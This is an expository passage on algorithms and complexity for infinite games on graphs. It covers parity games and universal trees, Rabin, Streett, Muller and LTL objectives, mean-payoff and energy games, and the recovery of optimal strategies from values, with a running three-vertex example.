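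The construction uses the fact that in any tree with n leaves, some branch at the root has at most half of the leaves to its left and at most half to its right. A universal tree can therefore consist of one subtree of height h − 1 for that middle branch, with a universal tree for about n/2 leaves on either side. Parys and Wiącek (2023) show in *Improved Complexity Analysis of Quasi-Polynomial Algorithms Solving Parity Games* that the result has at most n · C leaves, where C is the binomial coefficient "h − 1 + ⌊log n⌋ choose ⌊log n⌋" and ⌊log n⌋ is log n rounded down. For 1,024 leaves and height 50, C is about 6 × 10¹⁰ and the bound is about 6 × 10¹³, while the obvious tree, with 1,024 children at every vertex, has more than 10¹⁵⁰ leaves.

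Czerwiński and colleagues prove that every universal tree has at least C leaves, so the construction is within a factor of n of the best possible. Attaching k children to each leaf of any tree of height h − 1 with at most n/k leaves gives a tree of height h with at most n leaves, which must fit into the universal tree. The universal tree's vertices just above the leaves that have at least k children must therefore form the leaves of a universal tree for n/k leaves and height h − 1. Summing these requirements over all k gives a recursive, quasi-polynomial lower bound on the number of leaves.

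This rules out a polynomial algorithm that searches for progress measures in a smaller universal tree. To extend the conclusion to the other methods, Czerwiński and colleagues describe them all in terms of *separating automata*, following an observation by Bojańczyk and Czerwiński about the 2017 algorithm. A separating automaton reads the priorities along a play and may reject at some point. It must never reject a play from a graph with at most n vertices in which every cycle has an even largest priority, and it must reject every play that Player 1 loses. It may or may not reject any other play. Running such an automaton alongside a parity game gives a safety game in which Player 1 must avoid rejection. Play summaries, progress measures and Karoliina Lehtinen's register games, another quasi-polynomial method from 2018, all yield separating automata.

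The leaves of a universal tree can serve as the states of a separating automaton. Conversely, Czerwiński and colleagues prove that the states of any separating automaton contain a universal tree. The smallest automaton and the smallest universal tree therefore have the same size, and none of the three methods can run faster than quasi-polynomial time. *Parity games and universal graphs* (2018) proves the same limit differently, by adding transitions to a separating automaton until it becomes a universal graph and then a universal tree.

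This barrier does not rule out every faster algorithm. To solve a parity game, the automaton needs to reject only plays from graphs with at most n vertices in which every cycle is odd, not every play that Player 1 loses. The lower bound does not cover these more lenient automata, although all three methods use the stricter kind. The tree can also be smaller when the priorities are on the vertices, as in the running example, because a universal tree for n/2 leaves is then enough. Parys and Wiącek combine this with their sharper count of leaves to reduce the best previous time bound by a factor of about d² when d is much larger than log n, though the result is still quasi-polynomial. An algorithm that does not rely on separating automata could be faster still, and *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) announces an attractor-based one that takes time O(n² · (n + m)).

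## Rabin, Streett, Muller and temporal-logic objectives

A parity objective ranks all vertices in a single order of importance, and few specifications do this. The designer of a print server might require that every client who keeps asking for the printer keeps getting it, which makes one demand per client, with no ranking among the demands. This requirement is *omega-regular*, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the plays that satisfy it. A general method converts any game with an omega-regular objective into a parity game, but the parity game can be far larger. How hard it is to decide whether Player 1 can win therefore depends on the notation for the objective.

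### Five kinds of objective

A vertex *recurs* in a play if the token visits it infinitely often. All the objectives below except those in temporal logic depend only on which vertices recur. The examples use the arena with vertices a, b and c.

| Objective | Player 1 wins if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Muller: a list of sets | the set of recurring vertices is on the list | {a} and {b, c} |
| Rabin: pairs of a green and a red set | for some pair, a green vertex recurs and no red vertex does | ({b}, {c}) and ({b}, {a}): b recurs, but a and c do not both recur |
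| Streett: pairs of a request and a response set | for every pair, if a request recurs, so does a response | ({a}, {b}): if a recurs, so does b |
| Generalised parity: several priorities per vertex | the parity condition holds for each assignment of priorities | 2, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 1 on a, b, c |
| Linear temporal logic (LTL): a formula | the play satisfies the formula | "always, if c, then eventually a" |

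In the generalised parity example, the two demands conflict. From a, Player 1 can satisfy the first assignment by looping or the second by always moving to b, but not both, because the second requires infinitely many visits to b, and from there Player 2 can alternate between b and c.

Rabin and Streett objectives are complements. If Player 1 has a Rabin objective, Player 2 wins when, in every pair whose green set is visited infinitely often, the red set is too. This is a Streett objective with green as request and red as response. A single Rabin pair is a parity condition with priority 3 on red vertices, 2 on the other green vertices and 1 elsewhere. A Rabin objective is therefore a disjunction of parity conditions, and a Streett objective is a conjunction of parity conditions.

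### Rabin, Streett and generalised parity games

The proof that parity games need no memory used the fact that interleaving two lost plays gives a lost play. This also holds for a player with a Rabin objective. If, in both plays, the red partner of every recurring green set also recurs, then the same is true in the interleaved play. So if Player 1 can win a Rabin game, Player 1 can win it with a positional strategy.

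Player 2 may need memory, as the Rabin example in the table shows. If Player 2 always moves from b to a, Player 1 can win by always returning to b, so that b recurs without c. If Player 2 always moves from b to c, b recurs without a and Player 1 also wins. But Player 2 wins from every vertex by alternating the two moves, because then either all three vertices recur, or Player 1 eventually loops at a forever and b does not recur.

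Rabin games are in NP because a positional strategy is a short certificate. Once Player 1's moves are fixed, the checker looks for a path on which every pair fails. It splits the graph into strongly connected components, within which every vertex can reach every other. If a component contains a green vertex of some pair but no red vertex of that pair, the checker deletes the pair's green vertices from the component and splits it again. Any surviving component that contains a cycle gives Player 2 a winning path.

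Emerson and Jutla (1999), in *The Complexity of Tree Automata and Logics of Programs*, prove that the problem is also NP-hard. They work with automata on infinite trees, but Bertrand and colleagues present the idea as a game. The game is built from a Boolean formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z". Player 2 repeatedly picks a clause, and Player 1 answers with a literal (a variable or its negation) from that clause. Player 1 wins if some literal is picked infinitely often and its negation only finitely often, which is a Rabin objective with one pair per literal. If an assignment makes the formula true, Player 1 wins by always picking true literals. Conversely, if Player 1 can win, Player 1 can do so with a positional strategy, which always picks the same literal from a given clause. This strategy cannot pick x in one clause and not-x in another, since Player 2 would win by alternating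 between the two clauses. The chosen literals are therefore consistent and make the formula true.

Streett games are coNP-complete because, by determinacy, Player 1 wins one exactly when Player 2 does not win the complementary Rabin game. Generalised parity games are also coNP-complete, and *Generalized Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) shows that this holds even with only two parity conditions. A modified clause game shows why. The variables are numbered, and the literal for variable i has priorities 2i and 2i + 1 in the two conditions, while its negation has 2i + 1 and 2i. For the highest-numbered variable whose literals recur, one condition holds if only one of its literals recurs, and both conditions fail if both literals recur. The player who picks literals therefore needs only one of the two conditions, while the opponent needs both of the complementary ones.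 If Player 1 is the opponent, Player 1 wins exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The problem is in P if both the number of conditions and the number of priorities are bounded.

For Rabin games with k pairs, n vertices and m edges, the algorithm in *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees* (2024) takes time close to m · n · k!. The factor k! is about 2^(k log k), and *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games* (2023) gives a short proof that algorithms polynomial in n cannot avoid this growth if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis states that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes exponential time in the number of variables. An algorithm can still avoid the factorial if it is exponential in n instead. *Deciding regular games* (2024) does this with a table of all 2ⁿ sets of vertices, which is faster when there are many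 pairs and few vertices. Di Stasio and Vardi's *Rabin Games Revisited* (2026) achieves a similar trade-off by taking a procedure implicit in a 1972 proof by Michael Rabin and storing the answers to subproblems that it would otherwise solve repeatedly.

*Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (Hausmann, Jurdzinski and Piterman, 2026) shows that universal trees are useful for Streett games too. Progress on these games came later because the winning player may need memory, and universal trees seemed useful only where positional strategies suffice. For a game with n vertices and k pairs, the best earlier way to compute a Streett strategy was to build a parity game with n · k! vertices, which put the factor k! into the running time twice. The new algorithm works on the original arena and has this factor, which is 3,628,800 for ten pairs, only once.

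### The product of an arena and an automaton

The general method starts with a *deterministic parity automaton* for the objective. The automaton reads the play one vertex at a time. Its current state and the vertex determine its next state and a priority. It accepts the play if these priorities satisfy the parity condition.

The automaton for the Rabin example needs two states, A and C, which record whether the token visited a or c more recently. Reading b produces priority 2 and leaves the state unchanged. Reading a in state A, or c in state C, produces priority 1. Reading a in state C, or c in state A, produces priority 3 and switches the state. If a and c both recur, the automaton keeps switching states, so priority 3 recurs and it rejects. Otherwise it eventually stays in one state and accepts exactly when b recurs.

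Each vertex of the *product* game is a pair of an arena vertex and the automaton's state just before reading it. The pair's priority is the one the automaton produces when it reads that arena vertex.

| Product vertex | Owner | Priority | Edges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, A) | Player 1 | 1 | (a, A), (b, A) |
| (b, A) | Player 2 | 2 | (a, A), (c, A) |
| (c, A) | Player 1 | 3 | (b, C) |
| (a, C) | Player 1 | 3 | (a, A), (b, A) |
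| (b, C) | Player 2 | 2 | (a, C), (c, C) |
| (c, C) | Player 1 | 1 | (b, C) |

Any algorithm for parity games can solve this game. Player 2 wins from all six vertices by moving from (b, A) to (c, A) and from (b, C) to (a, C). The only cycles left are the loop at (a, A), with priority 1, and cycles whose largest priority is 3. This strategy is positional in the product. In the original arena it needs two memory states, and Player 2 moves from b to whichever of a and c the token did not visit last. In the same way, the winner of any omega-regular game has a finite-memory winning strategy that uses the automaton as its memory.

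The automaton has to be deterministic. A nondeterministic automaton for the same objective could guess at some moment that c will never occur again and then check only that b recurs. This is harmless when the whole play is known in advance, but in a game Player 2 could wait for the guess and then move to c.

The number of vertices in the product is the number of vertices in the arena times the number of states in the automaton, so the exponential growth comes from the automaton. The *latest appearance record*, a general construction for Muller objectives, lists all vertices in order of their most recent visit. In large arenas, one usually colours the vertices and lets the objective depend on which colours recur. The record then lists colours instead of vertices, so with d colours there are d! possible lists.

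### Zielonka trees and memory

The latest appearance record has d! states even for a simple objective. A smaller automaton comes from the *Zielonka tree*, which Zielonka introduced alongside the recursive algorithm for parity games. Its root is the set of all colours. The children of a set S are the largest subsets of S for which the other player wins if exactly those colours recur. The construction continues until no such subset remains. With each vertex as its own colour, the Rabin example gives this tree:

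- {a, b, c}: Player 2 wins
  - {a, b}: Player 1 wins
    - {a}: Player 2 wins
  - {b, c}: Player 1 wins
    - {c}: Player 2 wins

The automaton has one state for each branch from the root to a leaf. Levels count upwards from the leaves, with even numbers for sets where Player 1 wins. When the automaton reads a colour, it finds the lowest set on the current branch that contains the colour and outputs that set's level as the priority. It then moves to the next child of that set, returning to the first after the last. Here the leaves have level 1 and the root has level 3, and the two branches are the states A and C.

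This works because the highest set at which the automaton keeps changing child or completing a round of children has the same winner as the recurring colours, and that set's level is the largest priority that recurs. The set contains all the recurring colours. If the two had different winners, one of the set's children would also contain all these colours, but none does.

The tree also gives the exact amount of memory that Player 1 may need. Each leaf counts as 1. A set where Player 1 wins gets the sum of its children's numbers, because Player 1 has to defeat each child in turn and remember which one is next. A set where Player 2 wins gets only the largest of its children's numbers, because Player 1 can reuse the same memory for all of them. For Player 2 the rules are reversed. In the example, Player 1 needs max(1, 1) = 1 state and Player 2 needs 1 + 1 = 2, as the game above showed. Dziembowski,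 Jurdziński and Walukiewicz proved in 1997 that for every Muller objective some arena requires this much memory. But the automaton can be larger than necessary. Bertrand and colleagues give an objective with four colours for which Player 1 needs three memory states, while the tree has six branches and the latest appearance record has 24 lists.

These rules show which Muller objectives never require memory. Player 1 can always play positionally exactly when no set where Player 1 wins has more than one child in the tree, and these objectives are the Rabin objectives. Both players can always play positionally exactly when the tree is a single branch, and these objectives are the parity objectives. The player with a Streett objective, however, may need k! memory states, because the tree for k Rabin pairs can split k ways, then k − 1 ways, and so on.

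### Muller games and the length of the input

The same Muller objective can have a long or a short description, and the complexity of the game changes with it.

| Description of the Muller objective | Complexity |
|---|---|
| List of all winning sets of vertices | P |
| Zielonka tree | NP and coNP |
| List of winning sets of colours | PSPACE-complete |
| Zielonka tree with equal sets merged | PSPACE-complete |
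| Boolean formula over the vertices (Emerson–Lei) | PSPACE-complete |

In *Complexity Bounds for Regular Games*, Hunter and Dawar (2005) prove the PSPACE-completeness results and compare the lengths of the descriptions. Suppose a game has 20 red vertices and 20 blue ones, and Player 1 wins if red is the only colour that recurs infinitely often. This objective has one entry when written as a list of sets of colours, but 2²⁰ − 1 entries, more than a million, when written as a list of sets of vertices. An algorithm that is polynomial in the length of the longer list may therefore be exponential in the length of the shorter one.

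A recursive algorithm that removes one colour at a time solves Muller games in polynomial memory, because it stores only one subgame per level of recursion. The hardness proof is a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "there is an x such that for all y, …". In Bertrand and colleagues' version, the formula is a disjunction of clauses, each a conjunction of three literals. Player 1 repeatedly names a clause she claims is true, and Player 2 challenges one of its literals. The winner depends on the outermost variable that Player 2 challenges infinitely often. If the variable is quantified by "there is", Player 1 wins if only one of its literals recurs, because she must keep its value fixed. If it is quantified by "for all", she wins if both literals recur, because she must be able to handle both values. This rule can be encoded with at most three winning sets of colours per variable.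 Calude and colleagues solve Muller games with d colours in time O((dᵈ · n)⁵), which is polynomial when d is fixed.

Hunter and Dawar left open the complexity of Muller games whose input lists every winning set of vertices, and thought the problem unlikely to be in P. *Explicit Muller Games are PTIME* (Horn, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It processes each listed set after any listed subsets and checks whether Player 1 could visit every vertex in the set infinitely often if the token had to stay inside it. If not, the algorithm deletes the set from the list. If so, and Player 2 cannot leave the set, Player 1 wins there and on the attractor to it. If Player 2 can leave, the algorithm adds a vertex that represents Player 1's threat to win inside the set. Player 1 can move to this vertex from any of their vertices in the set, and Player 2 must then choose an exit. The algorithm handles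 each set once, so its running time is cubic. This does not give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, because a list of all winning sets for a parity objective can be exponentially long.

### Temporal logic

LTL formulas combine statements about the current vertex with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from LTL specifications is 2EXPTIME-complete, and games with LTL objectives have the same complexity. The standard algorithm translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, makes it deterministic, and solves the product game. Each of the first two steps can increase the size exponentially. A formula of length n may need a nondeterministic automaton with about N = 2ⁿ states, and the construction in *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2007)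 can turn N states into as many as 2 · Nᴺ · N!.

Some formulas force this growth. Suppose that a play consists of a series of n-bit words, a marker, and one last word, and that Player 1 wins if the last word also occurred before the marker. A formula of length about n² can express this by requiring that, at the start of some earlier word, each of the next n bits equals the corresponding bit after the marker. When a deterministic automaton reaches the marker, its state must record which of the 2ⁿ possible words have occurred. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words, so the automaton needs at least that many states, which is more than four billion for five-bit words. A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer, because it can guess which word will recur and store only that one.

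The 2EXPTIME-completeness of LTL games rules out a polynomial algorithm without any unproved assumption, unlike the NP-, coNP- and PSPACE-completeness results, because some problems in 2EXPTIME provably take more than exponential time. A polynomial algorithm for parity games would not change this, since it would speed up only the last step, after the automaton has already reached its full size.

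## Mean-payoff objectives

With a *mean-payoff* objective, Player 1 wants to maximize the long-run average of the weights along a play. This average depends on how often the token crosses each edge, whereas a parity objective depends only on which priorities recur. If the weights along a play are w₀, w₁, w₂, …, the average after k moves is (w₀ + … + wₖ₋₁)/k. On a lasso, this average converges to the average weight of the repeated cycle.

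On other plays the average may not converge. In the running example, the loop at a earns 1 per move, and the cycle through a and b earns (6 − 2)/2 = 2 per move. Suppose the token alternates between phases on the loop and phases on the cycle, and the k-th phase lasts k times as long as all earlier phases together. The average then falls towards 1 during each phase on the loop and rises towards 2 during each phase on the cycle.

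The payoff must therefore be either the *limit inferior*, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning (here 1), or the *limit superior*, the highest such level (here 2). The choice changes the payoff of this play, but it does not change the value of any game with a single mean payoff, because each player has an optimal strategy whose guarantee holds under both definitions. The choice matters, however, when Player 1 must keep several averages high at once.

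The running example has one more cycle, through b and c, which averages 3/2. If Player 1 always moves from a to b, the only cycles left average 2 and 3/2, so Player 1 gets at least 3/2. If Player 2 always moves from b to c, the only cycles left average 1 and 3/2, so Player 1 gets at most 3/2. So all three vertices have the value 3/2, and Player 1 can meet the threshold 3/2 from any of them but cannot meet the threshold 2. Player 1 had to stay on the loop at a to win under the parity objective, but staying there gives a mean payoff of only 1.

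### Positional determinacy

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that on a finite arena both players have positional strategies that are optimal from every vertex. One proof compares the infinite game with a finite game that stops when the token first revisits a vertex. The payoff of the finite game is the average weight of the cycle the token has just closed.

The finite game lasts at most n moves, so we can find its value by working backwards from the possible endings. From a, Player 1 can close the loop immediately and get 1, or go to b. From b, Player 2 can return to a, closing a cycle with average 2, or go to c, where the only move is back to b, closing a cycle with average 3/2. Player 2 therefore goes to c, and Player 1 goes to b because 3/2 is more than 1, so the value of the finite game from a is 3/2.

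Let x be the value of the finite game from some vertex. Player 1 can use an optimal strategy from the finite game to guarantee x in the infinite game. Player 1 keeps a record of the token's path. Whenever the token closes a cycle, Player 1 erases the cycle from the record and carries on as if the token had just reached that vertex for the first time. Each erased cycle averages at least x, and the record never has more than n − 1 edges. So if W is the largest absolute value of any weight, the total after k moves is at least k · x − 2nW. Divided by k, the second term tends to zero as k grows, so even the limit inferior of the average is at least x. In the same way, Player 2 can keep the total below k · x + 2nW, so even the limit superior is at most x. The infinite game thus has the value x under both definitions.

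These strategies need memory to keep the record, but the edge-removal argument for parity games shows that the players do not need it. As before, let some of Player 1's edges at a vertex u be red and the rest blue. Let r be the value at u when Player 1 may use only the red edges there, and s the value with only the blue ones. If Player 2 interleaves optimal strategies for the two smaller games, then, up to a fixed constant, the red moves earn at most r each on average and the blue moves at most s. Player 1 therefore cannot get more than the larger of r and s, and loses nothing by giving up the edges of the other colour at u.

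The fixed constant is essential. Two plays with low limits inferior can combine into a play with a high limit inferior if one play's average is high whenever the other's is low, but the bound on the totals prevents this.

As in parity games, the moves before the first visit to u do not affect the mean payoff, so Player 1 can repeat the step until each of their vertices has one outgoing edge left. The same argument works for Player 2.

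If both players use optimal positional strategies, the play eventually repeats a cycle with no repeated vertex forever, so the value is the average of at most n weights. From here on, the weights are integers, so every value is a fraction between −W and W with a denominator of at most n.

### Checking a strategy with Karp's algorithm

A search for negative cycles tests a positional strategy of Player 1 against a single threshold. The highest threshold that the strategy meets is the lowest average of any reachable cycle, and Richard Karp published a simple method for finding this average in 1978. Let Dₖ(v) be the smallest total weight of any walk with exactly k edges from the start vertex to v, or infinity if there is no such walk. The lowest average of any reachable cycle is

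min over v of max over k < n of (Dₙ(v) − Dₖ(v)) / (n − k),

where v ranges over the vertices that some n-edge walk reaches and k over the lengths for which Dₖ(v) is finite. A walk with n edges must contain a cycle, and comparing it with shorter walks to the same vertex shows how much the extra edges cost. Computing all the numbers Dₖ(v) takes n passes over the edges, or O(n · m) time.

Suppose Player 1 always moves from a to b in the running example, and the token starts at a. After one move, the token is at b with a total of 6. After two moves, it is at a with a total of 4 or at c with a total of 6. After three moves, it must be at b again, and the smallest possible total is 9, by going through c. The only shorter walk to b has one edge and a total of 6, so the formula gives (9 − 6)/(3 − 1) = 3/2, which is exactly the payoff that Player 1's strategy guarantees.

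A positional strategy for Player 1 is therefore a certificate that the value is at least μ, and one for Player 2 is a certificate that it is below μ. This places the threshold problem in NP and in coNP. A pair of strategies can also certify the exact value. The payoff that Player 1's strategy guarantees is at most the value, and the upper limit that Player 2's strategy enforces is at least the value, so if the two are equal, both strategies are optimal. In October 2026, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) described the threshold problem as one of the simplest combinatorial problems known to be in NP and coNP but not known to be in P. A month later, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm that is strongly polynomial for games without random moves. The older methods are slower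 in the worst case, but they show more directly where mean-payoff values come from.

### Playing for a fixed number of moves

Zwick and Paterson's pseudo-polynomial method approximates the infinite game by a game that lasts k moves and pays Player 1 the sum of the weights. Let νₖ(u) be the value of the k-move game from u. With no moves left, it is 0. Otherwise, the player who owns u picks the best first move:

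- νₖ₊₁(u) is the largest w + νₖ(v) over all edges from u to v with weight w, if u belongs to Player 1;
- νₖ₊₁(u) is the smallest such sum, if u belongs to Player 2.

In the running example the values develop as follows.

| Number of moves | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
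| 100 | 154 | 150 | 148 |

From the second row on, every two additional moves add 3 at each vertex. After 100 moves, the averages are 1.54, 1.50 and 1.48, close to the true value of 3/2.

Bertrand and colleagues show that νₖ(u) differs from k · val(u) by at most 2nW. Suppose Player 1 plays an optimal positional strategy in the k-move game. Removing cycles one by one from the path leaves at most n edges, which earn at least −W each, while the removed cycles average at least val(u) per edge. The total is therefore at least k · val(u) − 2nW. Player 2 can similarly keep it to at most k · val(u) + 2nW. In the example, the bound allows an error of 36, but the actual error never exceeds 4.5.

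Dividing by k gives an estimate of the value with an error of at most 2nW/k. Two different fractions with denominators of at most n are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so k = 4n³W moves are enough to leave only one such fraction as a candidate. Each move requires one pass over the edges, so computing all values takes O(n³ · m · W) time. For an integer threshold, 4n²W moves are enough, because any other possible value is at least 1/n away. In the running example, 4n³W is 648.

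The factor W makes the method pseudo-polynomial, and the number of moves can indeed grow with the weights. Suppose the edge from a to b had weight 1,000,006 and the edge from b to a had weight −1,000,002. Every cycle would keep its average, so the value would still be 3/2. But starting from a, Player 1 could collect the million once, which would still add about 1 to the average after a million moves.

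A best move in the k-move game can also be a poor choice in the infinite game. With an odd number of moves left, Player 1's best move from a is to b, as in the infinite game, but with an even number left, it is better to take the loop once and then go to b, because this gets the timing of the final moves right. A player who repeated the best first move of the 100-move game forever would stay on the loop and get 1 instead of 3/2.

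### Energy games

In an *energy game*, the weights are gains and losses of some resource, such as charge in a battery. Player 1 starts with some credit and has to keep the credit plus the sum of the weights so far at or above zero. The *energy value* of a vertex is the smallest starting credit with which Player 1 can do this forever, or infinity if no finite credit is enough.

A vertex has a mean-payoff value of at least 0 exactly when its energy value is finite. If the mean-payoff value is at least 0, Player 1 has a positional strategy that allows no cycle with a negative sum. Removing the complete cycles from any path then leaves fewer than n edges, so a credit of nW is enough. Conversely, if some finite credit is enough, the sum of the weights never falls below a fixed number, and dividing by the number of moves gives a limit inferior of at least 0.

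Bertrand and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds for games but not for individual plays. A play with weight −1 at moves 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and weight 0 at all others, has a mean payoff of 0, but its total falls without limit. Player 1 can always avoid such plays by choosing a positional strategy.

Subtracting any other threshold from every weight reduces the problem to threshold 0. For the threshold 3/2 in the running example, we also multiply by 2 to keep the weights whole, so each weight w becomes 2w − 3. The loop at a now has weight −1, the edges from a to b and back have weights 9 and −7, and the edges from b to c and back have weights −3 and 3.

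In 2011, Luboš Brim and four colleagues published an algorithm that computes the energy values by starting every vertex with a credit of 0 and raising the credits that are too low. To take an edge of weight w to a vertex with credit e, Player 1 needs a credit of e − w, or 0 if that is negative. A vertex of Player 1 gets the smallest of these requirements over its outgoing edges, and a vertex of Player 2 gets the largest.

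| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

In the first round, the credit at b rises to 7 because Player 2 can move to a, which uses 7 units of credit. In the second round, the credit at c rises to 4 because the edge to b provides only 3 of the 7 units needed there. The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. All credits are finite, so Player 1 can achieve a mean payoff of 3/2 from every vertex.

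After k rounds, the credits are exactly what Player 1 needs to survive k moves, so they never exceed the energy values. Once they stop changing, they are also enough to survive forever, because Player 1 can always choose an edge that leaves at least the credit listed at the next vertex. At a, this is the edge to b, where Player 1 arrives with at least 9 and needs only 7.

For the threshold 2, the weights become w − 2. From the third round on, the credit at b rises by 1 every two rounds, which makes the other credits rise too. No finite energy value can exceed nW, which is 12 for these weights, so the algorithm replaces any larger credit with infinity. Eventually, all three credits are infinite, which means that Player 1 cannot guarantee a mean payoff of at least 2 from any vertex.

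Each credit can rise at most about nW times. To avoid rescanning the whole graph in every round, the algorithm uses counters like those in the attractor computation. For each Player 1 vertex, a counter tracks how many of its edges now require more credit than the vertex has. The algorithm therefore runs in O(n · m · W) time, a factor of n faster than the k-move method for a fixed threshold.

Strategy improvement computes the same credits by fixing a positional strategy for Player 2, computing the credit that Player 1 needs against it, and looking for edges with which Player 2 could force Player 1 to need more. With the weights for threshold 3/2, if Player 2 starts by always moving from b to c, Player 1 needs a credit of only 3 at b. Moving to a would require a credit of 7, so Player 2 switches to that edge, after which no other switch helps.

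This example also shows that a Player 2 strategy that maximises the credit Player 1 needs may not minimise the mean payoff. Moving from b to a forces Player 1 to have a credit of 7, but if Player 2 always makes this move, Player 1 can get an average of 2. Moving to c limits Player 1 to an average of 3/2. The energy game for threshold 3/2 does not distinguish these averages because it only determines whether Player 1 can get at least 3/2.

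The credits also provide a certificate that can be checked one edge at a time. We adjust each edge's weight by adding the credit at the edge's start and subtracting the credit at its end. These adjustments cancel on any cycle, so they leave averages unchanged. For threshold 3/2, the edges from b and c then all have weight 0, the edge from a to b has weight 2, and the loop at a still has weight −1. Player 1 can therefore win by avoiding the only negative edge.

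Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan introduced such changes of weight in 1988. Their method assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each vertex so that the adjusted weights split the arena into two parts. Player 1 can stay in one part while following only edges of weight at least 0, and Player 2 can stay in the other while following only edges of weight at most 0. *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) gives a recursive way to find such potentials that treats both players alike. Most earlier algorithms favour one player because they compute energy values, which are finite only where that player wins. Vertices with a value of exactly 0 would break the symmetry, so Ohlmann first changes the weights slightly to make cycles with sum 0 positive while keeping negative cycles negative.

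### From thresholds to exact values

Binary search with threshold questions can find a mean-payoff value exactly, though it normally only approximates a value, because the possible mean-payoff values are fractions with denominators of at most n. The search only needs a procedure that compares values with 0, since multiplying every weight by q and then subtracting p turns a threshold of p/q into a threshold of 0.

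In the running example, the value at a lies between −2 and 6. Binary search tests the thresholds 2, 0, 1, 3/2, 7/4 and 13/8, in that order. The answer is yes for 0, 1 and 3/2 and no for the others, so the value is at least 3/2 and less than 13/8. It must be 3/2, the only fraction in this range with a denominator of 1, 2 or 3. After five questions, 5/3 would still have been possible, because it is also between 3/2 and 7/4.

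In general, the interval has to become shorter than 1/n², which takes about log(n²W) questions for each vertex. Testing a fractional threshold involves multiplying the weights by its denominator, and the larger weights make a pseudo-polynomial procedure slower on the later questions.

A procedure that computes values can then find optimal strategies by deleting edges, much as a yes-or-no algorithm can find winning strategies. It undoes any deletion that changes a value. Keeping only the loop at a would lower the value there from 3/2 to 1, while keeping only the edge to b changes no values. This method must compute the values of many modified games.

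### Recovering strategies from values

Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen asked whether knowing only the values of the original game makes it easier to find optimal strategies. Knowing the values does help in many related problems. For example, if the distance from a starting point to every vertex of a graph is known, one can find shortest paths in linear time by keeping only the edges whose length equals the difference between the distances to their endpoints.

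For mean payoffs, the corresponding test is too weak to identify optimal strategies. The value of a vertex is the largest value among its successors if it belongs to Player 1, and the smallest if it belongs to Player 2, so optimal strategies use only edges between vertices of equal value. In the running example, every vertex has value 3/2, so every edge passes this test, including the loop at a, which earns only 1 per move.

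The missing information is a second set of numbers, called *biases*. A bias measures the head start that one vertex has over another when both lead to the same long-run average. Where all values equal g, the biases satisfy

bias(u) = best choice, over the edges from u to v with weight w, of w − g + bias(v),

where the best choice is the maximum for Player 1 and the minimum for Player 2. In the running example, biases of 9/2, 0 and 3/2 for a, b and c satisfy the equations. At a, the edge to b gives 6 − 3/2 + 0 = 9/2, while the loop gives only 1 − 3/2 + 9/2 = 4. At b, moving to c gives 0 and moving to a gives 1, so Player 2 should move to c. If the values differ between vertices, the players compare the successors' values first and use the biases to break ties. Dorfman and Zwick note that values and biases together make it easy to find optimal strategies for both players.

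Finding both players' optimal strategies in a mean-payoff game from its values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. This holds even if every value is 0, and even if one player's optimal strategy is known and only the other's is missing.

In the last case, fixing the known strategy leaves a one-player problem, and Karp's algorithm can find a best response to that strategy, but a best response may not be optimal. Suppose Player 1 owns y and Player 2 owns x, each vertex has a loop of weight 0, and edges of weight −1 connect the two in both directions. Staying on the loop at x is optimal for Player 2. Against this strategy, Player 1 gets 0 from y either by looping or by moving to x. But only looping guarantees 0, because if Player 1 always moves to x, Player 2 can change strategy and keep sending the token back to y, which brings the average down to −1.

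The *escape-edge reduction* uses this difference between a best response and an optimal strategy. It starts with a game in which every value is 0 but no optimal strategy is known. It adds a vertex t whose only edge is a loop of weight 0, and gives each of Player 2's vertices an extra edge to t, also of weight 0. Escaping to t at the first opportunity is then an obvious optimal strategy for Player 2. If the token reaches any of Player 2's vertices, the payoff is 0. If it never does, it stays on Player 1's vertices, where no cycle can have a positive average weight, since otherwise Player 1 could guarantee a positive payoff in the original game.

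The new edges do not help Player 2 get below 0 either, so all values remain 0. An optimal strategy for Player 1 in the new game guarantees at least 0 against every strategy of Player 2, including those that never escape, so it is also optimal in the original game. We can write down Player 2's escape strategy without solving the game, so using it to find an optimal strategy for Player 1 is at least as hard as finding one in the original game. The same argument applies to finding Player 2's strategy if we swap the players and negate every weight.

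It remains to show that a game with unknown values can be turned into one whose values are all 0. Dorfman and Zwick do this in three steps:

1. Put a new vertex of Player 1 in the middle of every edge, and give both halves the weight of the original edge. From each new vertex, Player 1 may also jump to any original vertex at a very large cost. A single jump does not affect the long-run average, but repeated jumps are ruinous. Every vertex therefore gets the highest value μ of the original game.
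2. Make a copy of this game in which the players have exchanged roles and every weight has the opposite sign. All its values are −μ.
3. Combine the two games into one in which the players move in them alternately. Each value of the combined game is the average of μ and −μ, which is 0.

None of these steps requires knowing μ. But an optimal strategy for the combined game does not immediately give one for either part, because the best move in one game may depend on the token's position in the other. The reduction therefore tests the edges at each vertex by keeping one and deleting the rest. If the deletion lowers the value, the values in the combined game are no longer all 0, and a method that relies on their being 0 may return a wrong answer or never stop. Dorfman and Zwick run the tests for all edges at the vertex in parallel and check every answer with a cycle computation. At least one test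 must produce a pair of strategies that passes this check.

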